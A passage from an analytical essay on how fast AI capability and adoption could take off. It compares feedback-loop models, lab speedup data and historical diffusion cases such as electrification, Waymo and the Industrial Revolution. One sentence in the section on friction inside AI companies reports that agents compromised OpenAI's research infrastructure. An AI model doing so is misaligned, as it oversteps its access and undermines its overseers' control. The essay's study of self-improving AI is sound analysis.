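| Legal review and the regulator's approval | 16 | 14 |
| Total | 52 | 26 |

The agents connect the databases eight times as fast, but the whole project goes only twice as fast. Passing on what the agents learned to a second insurer with the same database would save at most two more weeks. The developer can't pass on everything they learn, because no insurer wants its rivals to know how it detects fraud.

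Scott Alexander, who wrote the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, expects AI to shorten the last step too. He thinks AI companies with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could use it to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape. He also cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. But an official who drafts a ruling in an hour with AI may still have to allow 60 days for public comments, and only a legislature can change that. The claim that a superintelligence could persuade legislatures is also a forecast, so it isn't evidence that other forecasts need no discount.

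Alexander also objects to judging AI by the hours people spend on it. He points out that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and that a government aide could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. He is right that hours of use are a poor measure of influence, but workers' estimates of time saved and executives' reports about their firms are also evidence that AI's effects on output are small.

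### Programmers and their agents

Software development is a favorable test of whether AI can do the work needed to adopt it, because the field is digital, automated tests catch many mistakes, and programmers don't need a license. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. American factories took about four decades to make a comparable switch to electric motors.

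AI companies also provide direct evidence that agents can help people use complicated systems. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), several teams used to hold office hours for researchers who had technical trouble with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with very little explanation. Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. Finding it would normally have taken two or three days.

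Once Claude sped up coding at Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck because engineers couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it. AI can do some of this review too. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The same problem occurs in security on a larger scale. Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected organizations, found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks, and the software's maintainers now struggle to fix them fast enough.

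Outside the AI companies, programmers are producing more code. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about one billion commits, or saved changes, in 2025. By mid-2026 the rate was 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. An AI agent may save its work far more often than a person, so useful software has probably grown much less than fourteenfold. Developers also have to spend time checking code they don't trust. The investor Tunguz cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools but only 29% trusted them.

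AI companies are also unusual adopters because they build the agents and spend heavily on using them. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over a working year. Few other employers would spend that much on each employee. The programming evidence justifies forecasting a much shorter delay for software companies with money and skilled staff. It is less relevant to the insurer, whose longest remaining steps in the example are staff training and approval.

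### How AI could speed up AI

A takeoff in capability might need no insurers at all. Davidson and colleagues' software-hardware model treats AI as a kind of labor, and measures the supply of it as

AI labor = software quality × number of chips × quality of each chip.

Better software lets the same chips do more work. A company can use the extra AI labor to improve the software again, design better chips, or produce ordinary goods and spend the income on more chips. Each use adds more AI labor, which creates the feedback loop.

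Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so the loop has to overcome diminishing returns. In the model, each field of research has a number, r, that measures these returns. If research effort keeps growing by 1% a year, quality eventually grows by r% a year.

The simplest case is a company in which AI does all the software research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software quality then doubles the research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. When the first takes 12 months and each later one takes 20% less time, the total for any number of doublings is

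12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

Software quality would become infinite after five years. Economists call this a singularity. Some physical limit would stop it first, but perhaps not before enormous progress. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If each took 20% longer, the company would achieve just under four doublings in the same five years.

The full model adds the rest of the economy. With Davidson and colleagues' estimates, growth becomes explosive if

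(0.5 × general research) + production + software research + (5 × chip research) > 1,

where each term is the share of that field's tasks that AI performs. General research means research into all other technology. It has a low weight because new ideas there have become much harder to find, while chip research has a high weight because chips have improved so quickly for the effort spent on them. The weight of 1 for software is a rounded figure. Estimates of r range from 0.825 for Stockfish, a chess program, to about 1.3 for other software.

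| What AI automates | Sum, over the range for software |
|---|---|
| All software research and nothing else | 0.83 to 1.30 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1.15 to 1.63 |
| Half of software research and 5% of everything else | 0.74 to 0.98 |

The top row represents a takeoff confined to the software teams of AI companies, and the evidence isn't enough to determine whether it would happen. Forethought, the research organization where Davidson works, is similarly uncertain, and puts the chance that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. Its estimates are higher for loops that also involve hardware, at about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, but those loops need chip factories. The software loop avoids most physical friction, but it is also the least likely of the three to sustain accelerating progress.

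Automating a little of the work outside software research makes a large difference. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. That economy reaches a singularity within six years. By the earlier estimates, most of the help from that 5% comes from chip research, which also takes place in a few companies. Production contributes only 0.05 to the sum. This supports the claim that capability can take off without wide adoption, if companies can manufacture the better chips without long delays.

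The result depends on estimates of r from periods when people did the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists two related open problems: estimating from data when acceleration would sustain itself once economic feedback is included, and modeling research taste, the judgment about which ideas are worth pursuing.

### Friction inside an AI company

An AI company can give its own staff a new model as soon as it works. Alexander notes that such companies are lightly regulated and extremely good at using AI, so worries about slow diffusion mostly don't apply to them, though limits on chips and time are harder to overcome.

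A laboratory with enough chips to run 100 experiments at once, each lasting two weeks, can complete 2,600 a year. If AI researchers come up with ten times as many ideas, the laboratory still completes 2,600 experiments. It can get more from its chips by choosing better experiments, testing ideas on smaller models, or making the code more efficient. AI is good at making code more efficient. In a standard test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that real training runs would speed up far less, because the test starts from code with a lot of room for improvement.

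Some experiments also have to wait for the results of others. If the next major advance takes eight large training runs in sequence, and each lasts three months, it will take two years no matter how many researchers work on it. Epoch AI argues that such limits on doing research in parallel could delay a singularity. The problem may not show up in past growth rates, because human research teams never grew a thousandfold in a year.

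Safety measures can cause delays too. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a training service and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the newest models it meant to release. In August it added restrictions after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. The restrictions slowed work on the most capable model much more than they slowed research as a whole.

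### How much faster is AI research now?

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff. Before June, they had run for less time than the staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure adds up the hours of agents running in parallel, so it doesn't mean that one AI did three days of research in a day. The total also includes time when an agent runs without making progress.

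OpenAI also says it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Each researcher ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, although the company also had much more computing power by then. People still do most of the steering. They intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

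The best-known estimate of the overall speedup comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's trials had shown how badly programmers can misjudge such gains.

Even a true fourfold gain in staff output would speed up research by less than that. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, says that the steps that haven't become faster limit the speed of the whole process. If half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments, and AI makes the other half four times as fast, then

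overall speedup = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4) = 1.6.

If waiting takes up half of a project's time, even infinitely fast staff could only double the project's speed. If waiting took up just 10% of the time, staff working four times as fast would speed up the project by a factor of 3.1. The share of time spent waiting therefore matters about as much as the ability of the agents, and it may grow as agents do the other work faster.

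Research taste could be another limit. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

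Agents do better when people set the goal. Anthropic gave a team of them the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

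AI capability seems to be improving faster than before. Anthropic reports that the length of the tasks AI can complete now doubles about every four months, instead of every seven months as before. In March 2024 its best model could handle software tasks that take a person four minutes, and two years later its best model could handle tasks that take 12 hours. AI's help with research may have contributed, but so may the rapid growth in spending on chips.

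Some observers accept that AI is speeding up research but don't expect a fast takeoff. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes self-improvement as real but insufficient. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. This view is plausible partly because agents have done best at tasks where success can be tested. An automated laboratory could quickly get much better at programming and mathematics but improve slowly at running a company or calming a frightened patient, because it has no quick way to score either.

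### Can AI learn enough inside a laboratory?

That possibility was the main subject of *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 exchange between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy. Narayanan argued that AI has to learn many skills on the job, where mistakes can be expensive. A travel agent program that books the wrong flight costs someone money, so few people will volunteer to help it learn.

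Cotra replied that skills might transfer. An AI that had practiced ten million times on video games might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of ten million. If so, companies could do most of the training in simulations and through internal use. She worried that they would concentrate on AI research and put little effort into other products, which would become much easier to build later. The rest of the world would then see few effects for years, followed by very large ones.

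Narayanan named several things that would change his mind. One was an agent reliable enough for a task like shopping or planning a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Another was a practical skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that a company had developed almost entirely in a laboratory. AI's progress in programming since then doesn't settle the question, because programming is one of the easiest skills to practice in a laboratory.

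Cotra also asked Narayanan what he would think if AI companies revealed that they were letting AI lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums of money. He said that would be very strong evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published some of the internal data both wanted. At these companies, agents do most of the coding and a growing share of the experiments, while people set the priorities. That falls short of what Cotra described, but it is much closer than anything the companies could have reported in April 2025.

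### Limits outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in AI as Normal Technology, that self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence because better technical design can't remove the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI. This is convincing for deployment, since better design can't give a system a medical license. It is less convincing for building AI, because a more efficient model needs fewer chips and less power for the same work. Better design can therefore ease a shortage of either without adding to the supply. They also wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement, which is harder to maintain now that agents carry out research tasks lasting several days.

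Citadel Securities (2026) makes a related argument about jobs and the economy. According to Fortune (2026), the firm was replying to a viral essay that imagined US unemployment above 10% by mid-2028 because AI had replaced office workers. Citadel Securities answers that adoption usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off as the remaining customers have less to gain. It adds that the share of people using AI at work every day had been stable, and that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. The rise in advertisements is weak evidence against AI's usefulness, because cheaper programming can lead firms to order more software and hire more people to direct AI agents.

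Citadel Securities concludes that the price of computing limits how far AI can replace office workers, however quickly the algorithms improve. If firms tried to replace these workers all at once, they would bid up the price of chips. An agent that costs $16 an hour is much cheaper than an employee who costs $50, but at $60 an hour most firms would keep the employee. The limit can move, though. If engineers learned to run four times as many agents on each chip, the price of chip time could quadruple without making an agent more expensive.

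The economist who writes Offsetting Behaviour accepts that old institutions change slowly but doubts that surveys of workers would show new ones taking over. If a few small firms with 2% of an industry's workers used AI to win 20% of its sales, the share of workers who rely on AI would hardly change.

Capability could still take off inside AI companies. But these companies buy chips with money from customers and from investors who expect more customers, so they would have to slow down too if adoption elsewhere stalled for long enough. A forecast of capability therefore needs to account for experiments, chip supply and funding, but not for delays such as the time a hospital takes to retrain its nurses.

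AI agents that write integration code and train staff could bring gains sooner than the history of electricity or computers suggests, especially in software. But a feedback loop inside AI laboratories would raise economic output only if firms put the resulting AI to work, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues state in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Anthropic expects bottlenecks to set the pace of change for most people even if AI builds its own successors. It points out that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election.

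## Which historical cases does AI takeoff most resemble?

Models of feedback loops and bottlenecks start from how AI works, but a forecaster can also start from history and ask how long similar changes took. A city planning a subway line, for example, can look up 50 lines that other cities have finished. If half of them opened at least two years late, the planners should expect a similar delay, even if they can't say what will cause it. Forecasters call this reference-class forecasting, and the 50 lines are the reference class. The method corrects for problems that planners overlook, because similar problems contributed to the past delays. It works for subways because one subway is much like another. AI resembles apps in some ways and electric motors in others, so the forecast depends on which features the forecaster matches.

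The comparison can also change depending on which technology is counted. Epoch AI points out that adoption has taken decades if the technology is language models in general rather than ChatGPT. Google may have used transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT, to run its search engine for billions of people before the current chatbots. If transformers are the technology counted, most users may therefore have adopted it without noticing.

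### How long do technologies take to arrive?

The broadest evidence comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries over two centuries. It finds that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

In a draft with the same title, Comin and Hobijn (2008) explain how they estimated these lags. They inferred each country's starting date from the shape of its usage curve, because use of a new technology tends to grow quickly at first and then more slowly. If car use is still climbing steeply in one country after it has leveled off in another, and incomes don't explain the difference, the first country probably started later. The method gave plausible and precise dates for about two-thirds of the 1,278 country-technology pairs. Most of the others implied that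 a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention, and Comin and Hobijn discarded them.

In the World Intellectual Property Organization working paper *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extend the approach to 31 technologies and find an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) | Average lag in years (Fink and colleagues) |
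|---|---|---|---|
| Steamships and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 119 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | not included | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | not included | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | not included | 2 |

In the 2008 draft, the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country fell by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later the technology was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology. This is evidence that cheap copying doesn't explain all of the recent speed. The lag also can't keep shrinking at that pace. If it did, starting from the internet's eight-year lag, a technology invented in 2022 would reach the average country about nine years before its invention.

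Part of the apparent acceleration is an artifact of the data. Comin and Hobijn's records end in 2003, and they included a country only if it had more than ten years of figures for a technology. A country that first went online in 1998 was therefore left out of the internet average, which covers only 60 countries. The longest internet lags in the results are about 11 years, close to the maximum the rule allows. Lags also shrank for older technologies, which don't have this problem, so the trend is probably real but less steep for recent technologies than it looks.

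Another weakness of the two-year figure for 4G is that it measures deployment rather than diffusion. Fink and colleagues measured the share of people who live within reach of a 4G network, whether or not they use it. Solar power and electric cars took decades despite being recent, though partly because the count starts early. For electric cars, it starts with a prototype that General Motors built in 1973.

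Even an accurate adoption lag is a poor guide to economic effects. By the 2008 estimates, the United States adopted electricity around 1902, about 20 years after its invention, but factories got most of their gains in the 1920s. Countries can also use a technology lightly for a long time after adopting it. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted about 53% as intensively as rich ones do.

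### Fifty years to spread across one country

A technology can reach a country quickly but remain in only a few cities. *The diffusion of new technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2025) used job advertisements to track American technologies and found that the related jobs take around 50 years to spread fully across the country.

To build their list of technologies, Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024, working paper) searched US patents for phrases that nobody had used before 1970 and kept those that matched Wikipedia pages about technologies. This left 1,286 technologies, including cloud computing, smartphones and machine learning. They then found 51 million online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned at least one of the phrases.

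New technologies started in very few places. Silicon Valley and the cities between Boston and Washington produced 56% of the technologies with the largest economic impact. In the first decade after a technology emerged, a measure of its jobs' geographic concentration fell by 18.5%. At that pace, it would take about 54 years for the jobs to become evenly distributed. The jobs also slowly became less specialized, with the share requiring a college degree falling from 57% to 50% over 30 years. Jobs that involve using a technology spread fastest, while the skilled work of developing it stayed concentrated in its birthplace for about four decades.

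Many of these technologies are software, so being cheap to copy evidently did not make the related jobs spread quickly. But job advertisements show where firms hire for expertise in a technology, not where people use it. Millions of people use cloud storage in towns where no employer advertises for cloud engineers. Employers also stop mentioning a technology once they expect everyone to know it, which makes old technologies look less widespread than they are. The 50-year figure is therefore a better guide to how long AI jobs will stay concentrated around San Francisco than to how long AI use will take to spread to places like Ohio.

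Early data on AI use fit that distinction. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compared each place's share of Claude conversations with its share of working-age people. Washington, DC, and Utah had nearly four times as many conversations as expected from their populations, ahead of California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. Differences between countries were much larger. Singapore had 4.6 times as many conversations as expected, and India had 0.27 times as many. The figures cover one company's chatbot in mid-2025, so they may reflect Claude's customers as much as AI use in general.

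### AI beside five earlier technologies

Averages over many technologies don't show which features make one spread faster than another. Five of these features matter most to the exemption claim: the cost of one more unit, how far the technology can use equipment people already have, how much complementary investment it needs (spending on equipment, skills, data and new ways of working), how exposed it is to regulation, and whether it speeds up its own development.

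| Technology | Cost of one more unit | Use of existing equipment | Complementary investment | Regulation | Speeds its own development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrification | High: every site needs wiring and motors | Low: companies had to build the grid | High: factories needed new layouts | Medium: power lines need permits, but motors in a factory mostly don't | Weakly: electric tools help make electrical equipment |
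| Personal computer | Medium: each is a machine, though prices fell fast | Medium: it needs only a power socket, but early buyers had no network | High in firms: new skills and procedures | Low: anyone may buy one | Moderately: engineers design chips on computers |
| Consumer internet apps | Near zero: a download and some server time | High: users already own phones | Low: most need no training | Low at launch | Weakly: data from users improve the app |
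| Electronic health records | Low for the software, high for installation | Medium: clinics had computers, but their records were on paper | High: retraining and links between systems | High: privacy and payment rules | No: better records don't write better software |
| Self-driving cars | High: each needs a car and sensors | Medium: the roads exist, the cars don't | High: depots, charging and remote staff | High: companies need permits to carry passengers | Weakly: more driving supplies more data |
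| AI in late 2026 | Near zero for a short answer, substantial for a large team of agents | High for chatbots; heavy use needs new data centers | Low for drafting a letter, high for redesigning a firm | Low for most office work, high in medicine and law | Moderately, and increasingly: agents write code and run experiments for AI companies |

Which historical case AI resembles depends on how it is used. A person who asks a chatbot to shorten an email needs no training or permission, so this use resembles a consumer app. A hospital that wants AI to diagnose patients has to connect its records, retrain its doctors and satisfy regulators, as it did when it adopted electronic records. Appel and colleagues find signs of both patterns among businesses that build on Claude. These customers were not very sensitive to price, which suggests that cost isn't holding them back. But complex uses depended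 on giving the model the right information, and some firms may first have to reorganize their data at considerable expense.

The features AI shares with past technologies don't matter equally, so counting them wouldn't settle which technology it resembles most. Health-record software was cheap to copy, but that did little to bring the forecast savings sooner. The pace of adoption can also vary greatly within one technology. According to Appel and colleagues, farm households got electricity more than 30 years after cities did, because each farm needed a long and expensive line. AI forecasters have to account for similar variation between a software company and a rural clinic.

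### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars combine software that can be copied for free with vehicles that can't, and many forecasts about them included dates. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. He was right in a narrow sense, because in April 2017 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, began offering rides to selected families around Phoenix, Arizona, with an employee behind the wheel.

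The forecasts of mass use were much less accurate. In March 2018 Waymo and Jaguar announced plans for up to 20,000 self-driving cars in the first two years of production, enough to give a million rides a day. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla had none at the end of 2020. Waymo had opened a fully driverless service to the public that October, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

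Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that Waymo's driverless service had reached 14 cities by September 2026. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a news report that the company has about 4,000 cars and wants 8,000 by the end of 2026. If Waymo meets the 20,000-car target, its fleet will reach the size of the Jaguar plan more than seven years after the company first hoped to put those Jaguars into service.

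California publishes the best data on Waymo ridership. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports about 51,000 rides a day there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. At that growth rate, California would reach a million rides a day in a little over seven years. The cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter, and they needed help from remote staff about four times per 100 rides. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion, though some of the loss belongs to other projects.

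Before 2020, these self-driving forecasts failed mostly because the software didn't work, which isn't friction, so those failures are weak evidence against the exemption claim. A car that handles 99% of situations still needs a driver, and engineers spent most of the decade on the remaining 1%. Friction has mattered more since then. Waymo could copy its Phoenix software to another car in minutes, but it took almost six years to expand from one city to 14. Each new city needed cars, depots, charging, local testing and often permission. Some of that time also went into improving the software for freeways and bad weather, so friction doesn't account for all six years.

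Evidence of safety takes time to collect too. American drivers cause or suffer about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no deadlier, a company needs about

3 ÷ (1.2 deaths ÷ 100 million miles) = 250 million miles without a death.

A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would need 50 years to cover 250 million miles. Waymo could now do it in 15 months, since it adds 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Regulators let Waymo open with far less evidence than this, and a company can learn about minor collisions much sooner. Still, confidence grew slowly while fleets were small and can grow quickly now because larger fleets accumulate miles faster. In California, Waymo's rate of reported collisions fell to 6.0 per million miles in the third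 quarter, the lowest in seven quarters.

A serious accident can undo years of expansion. In October 2023 a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another vehicle had hit her. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and a little over a year later its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service. Cheap copying makes this risk worse, because cars running the same software may share a fault, whereas one taxi driver's mistake doesn't take other drivers off the road. In 2026 Waymo halted freeway driving for more than two months, and its California rides fell during the pause.

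Self-driving cars are a poor guide to AI for office work, because a driving error can kill someone, while a chatbot that writes a bad paragraph rarely hurts anyone. They are a better guide to AI that acts without supervision where mistakes can cause serious harm, such as prescribing drugs or controlling a power grid. Even for those uses, the history of self-driving cars doesn't support predicting an indefinite delay, because Waymo's California rides would still double in less than two years at the current growth rate.

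### A sudden inflow of skilled workers

AI that can do a whole job would resemble a new employee more than a new machine, so technology adoption may be the wrong kind of precedent for it. Economies have absorbed large numbers of new employees before. Immigration, mostly from the collapsing Soviet Union, raised Israel's population by about 12% between 1990 and 1994, and many of the newcomers were engineers, doctors and scientists.

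Economic theory predicts that such an inflow of workers raises output quickly. If labor receives 60% of income, adding 10% more workers raises output by about 6% at first, and by close to 10% once firms have bought equipment for them. In Israel, unemployment rose to about 11% in 1992 and fell to about 8% by 1994. Israeli firms didn't need forty years to reorganize, because an engineer who joins a team can learn how it works and adapt to it.

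This historical case best fits the AI Futures Project's argument that AI spreads easily because it resembles a person. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the related point that AI may work out how to use new technologies, as skilled workers once did.

Israel's experience also shows that people face friction. Many immigrant doctors and engineers first worked in jobs far below their training while they learned Hebrew, and the doctors also needed Israeli licenses. AI wouldn't face the language barrier because it already writes fluent Hebrew, but it can't get a medical license.

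The immigration analogy also fails in other ways. Immigrants can lay bricks and care for patients, while today's AI does digital work, so it adds workers to only part of the economy. Immigrants rent homes and buy food, which creates demand for other people's work, while AI agents create demand for chips and electricity. The scale also differs. The million agents that half a million chips could run in the earlier example would work as many hours as 4.2 million people, or about 2.5% of the US labor force. If every hour were as productive as a person's, output would rise by about 1.5%, which is useful but far short of a takeoff. Unlike immigration, though, the number of agents can keep doubling for as long as companies can build enough chips.

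### A change in the growth rate itself

Forecasters who expect an economic takeoff often compare AI with the Industrial Revolution, because it changed how fast economies grow, not only how much they produce. Fink and colleagues note that income per person worldwide has risen more than tenfold since the Industrial Revolution began. A tenfold rise over 200 years is growth of about 1.2% a year, compared with close to zero in the centuries before.

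The comparison suggests that growth could rise to several times its present rate, but not how many times. English income per person grew by about 0.2% a year between 1270 and 1700, so a rise to 1.2% was a sixfold increase. The same increase from today's 2% would bring growth to 12% a year. World income per person probably no more than doubled in the 1,800 years before 1800, which is less than 0.04% a year. From that baseline, growth rose about thirtyfold, and the same increase today would mean 60% a year. The 19% in Christiano's slow takeoff is above the first result and far below the second.

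The change was also gradual. British income per person grew by only about 0.5% a year between 1700 and 1870, a period that includes the entire Industrial Revolution as historians usually date it. James Watt's improved steam engine went on sale in the 1770s but did not make Britain rich within ten years. Machines took even longer to spread to other countries. Fink and colleagues estimate that the average country adopted mechanized cotton spinning 117 years after its invention in 1779.

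Worldwide adoption was slow during the Industrial Revolution, but Britain and other early adopters grew faster. A few AI companies or a single country could likewise grow faster while adoption elsewhere is slow. The Industrial Revolution also shows that forecasts based on reference classes can miss unprecedented changes. A forecaster in 1750 who studied the spread of windmills and printing presses would have had no reason to expect sustained growth of 1% a year.

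The Industrial Revolution is good evidence that the rate of economic growth can change, but weak evidence that AI will change it, because it is a single event with disputed causes. Historians have credited cheap coal, high wages, science, trade and political institutions, and a forecaster can't tell whether AI shares the decisive feature without knowing what it was.

### The best match changes with the forecast

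In November 2022, different historical cases would have suggested different timelines for when ChatGPT and its successors would matter. US productivity growth picked up about 15 years after the PC went on sale in 1981, and the same delay would put AI's effect on productivity at about 2037. Factories began using electric motors in 1883 and got most of their gains in the 1920s, which would put the effect at about 2060. The history of apps would have suggested a hundred million users within a few years or even months. These forecasts are compatible, because the first two are about output and the last is about users.

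AI's growth in users most resembles that of consumer apps, which share its low cost and its use of phones and networks that people already have. But the resemblance has limits. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A forecast based on American phone owners would be too high for places where fewer people have a good connection.

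The PC is a better match than electrification for the economic output of AI that assists people at work. It also entered existing offices one desk at a time and paid off only after firms changed their procedures. AI should be somewhat faster, because firms already have the computers it needs. For AI that could replace whole employees, the inflow of skilled workers is more relevant, and it suggests years instead of decades. Applying that case to today's AI assumes that AI can replace whole employees, which current systems can do only in some jobs.

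None of these cases fits AI capability itself well, because none of the technologies did most of the work of improving itself. Bengio and colleagues think progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and they give AI that speeds up AI research as an example of what could cause the acceleration. Earlier technologies had weaker versions of this loop. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and machinists used lathes to make parts for better lathes, but people still had to think of the improvements.

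AI takeoff most resembles the development of computer chips. Engineers have designed each generation of chips on computers that contain the previous one. Those computers have become millions of times faster, yet for decades the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at the same rate, roughly every two years. Better tools may only have offset the difficulty of each new improvement, which kept growing, in which case AI research could also advance at a steady pace. Or the engineers may have limited the pace, in which case AI that replaces them could accelerate progress. The history of chips doesn't show which explanation is right, because the industry has always needed engineers.
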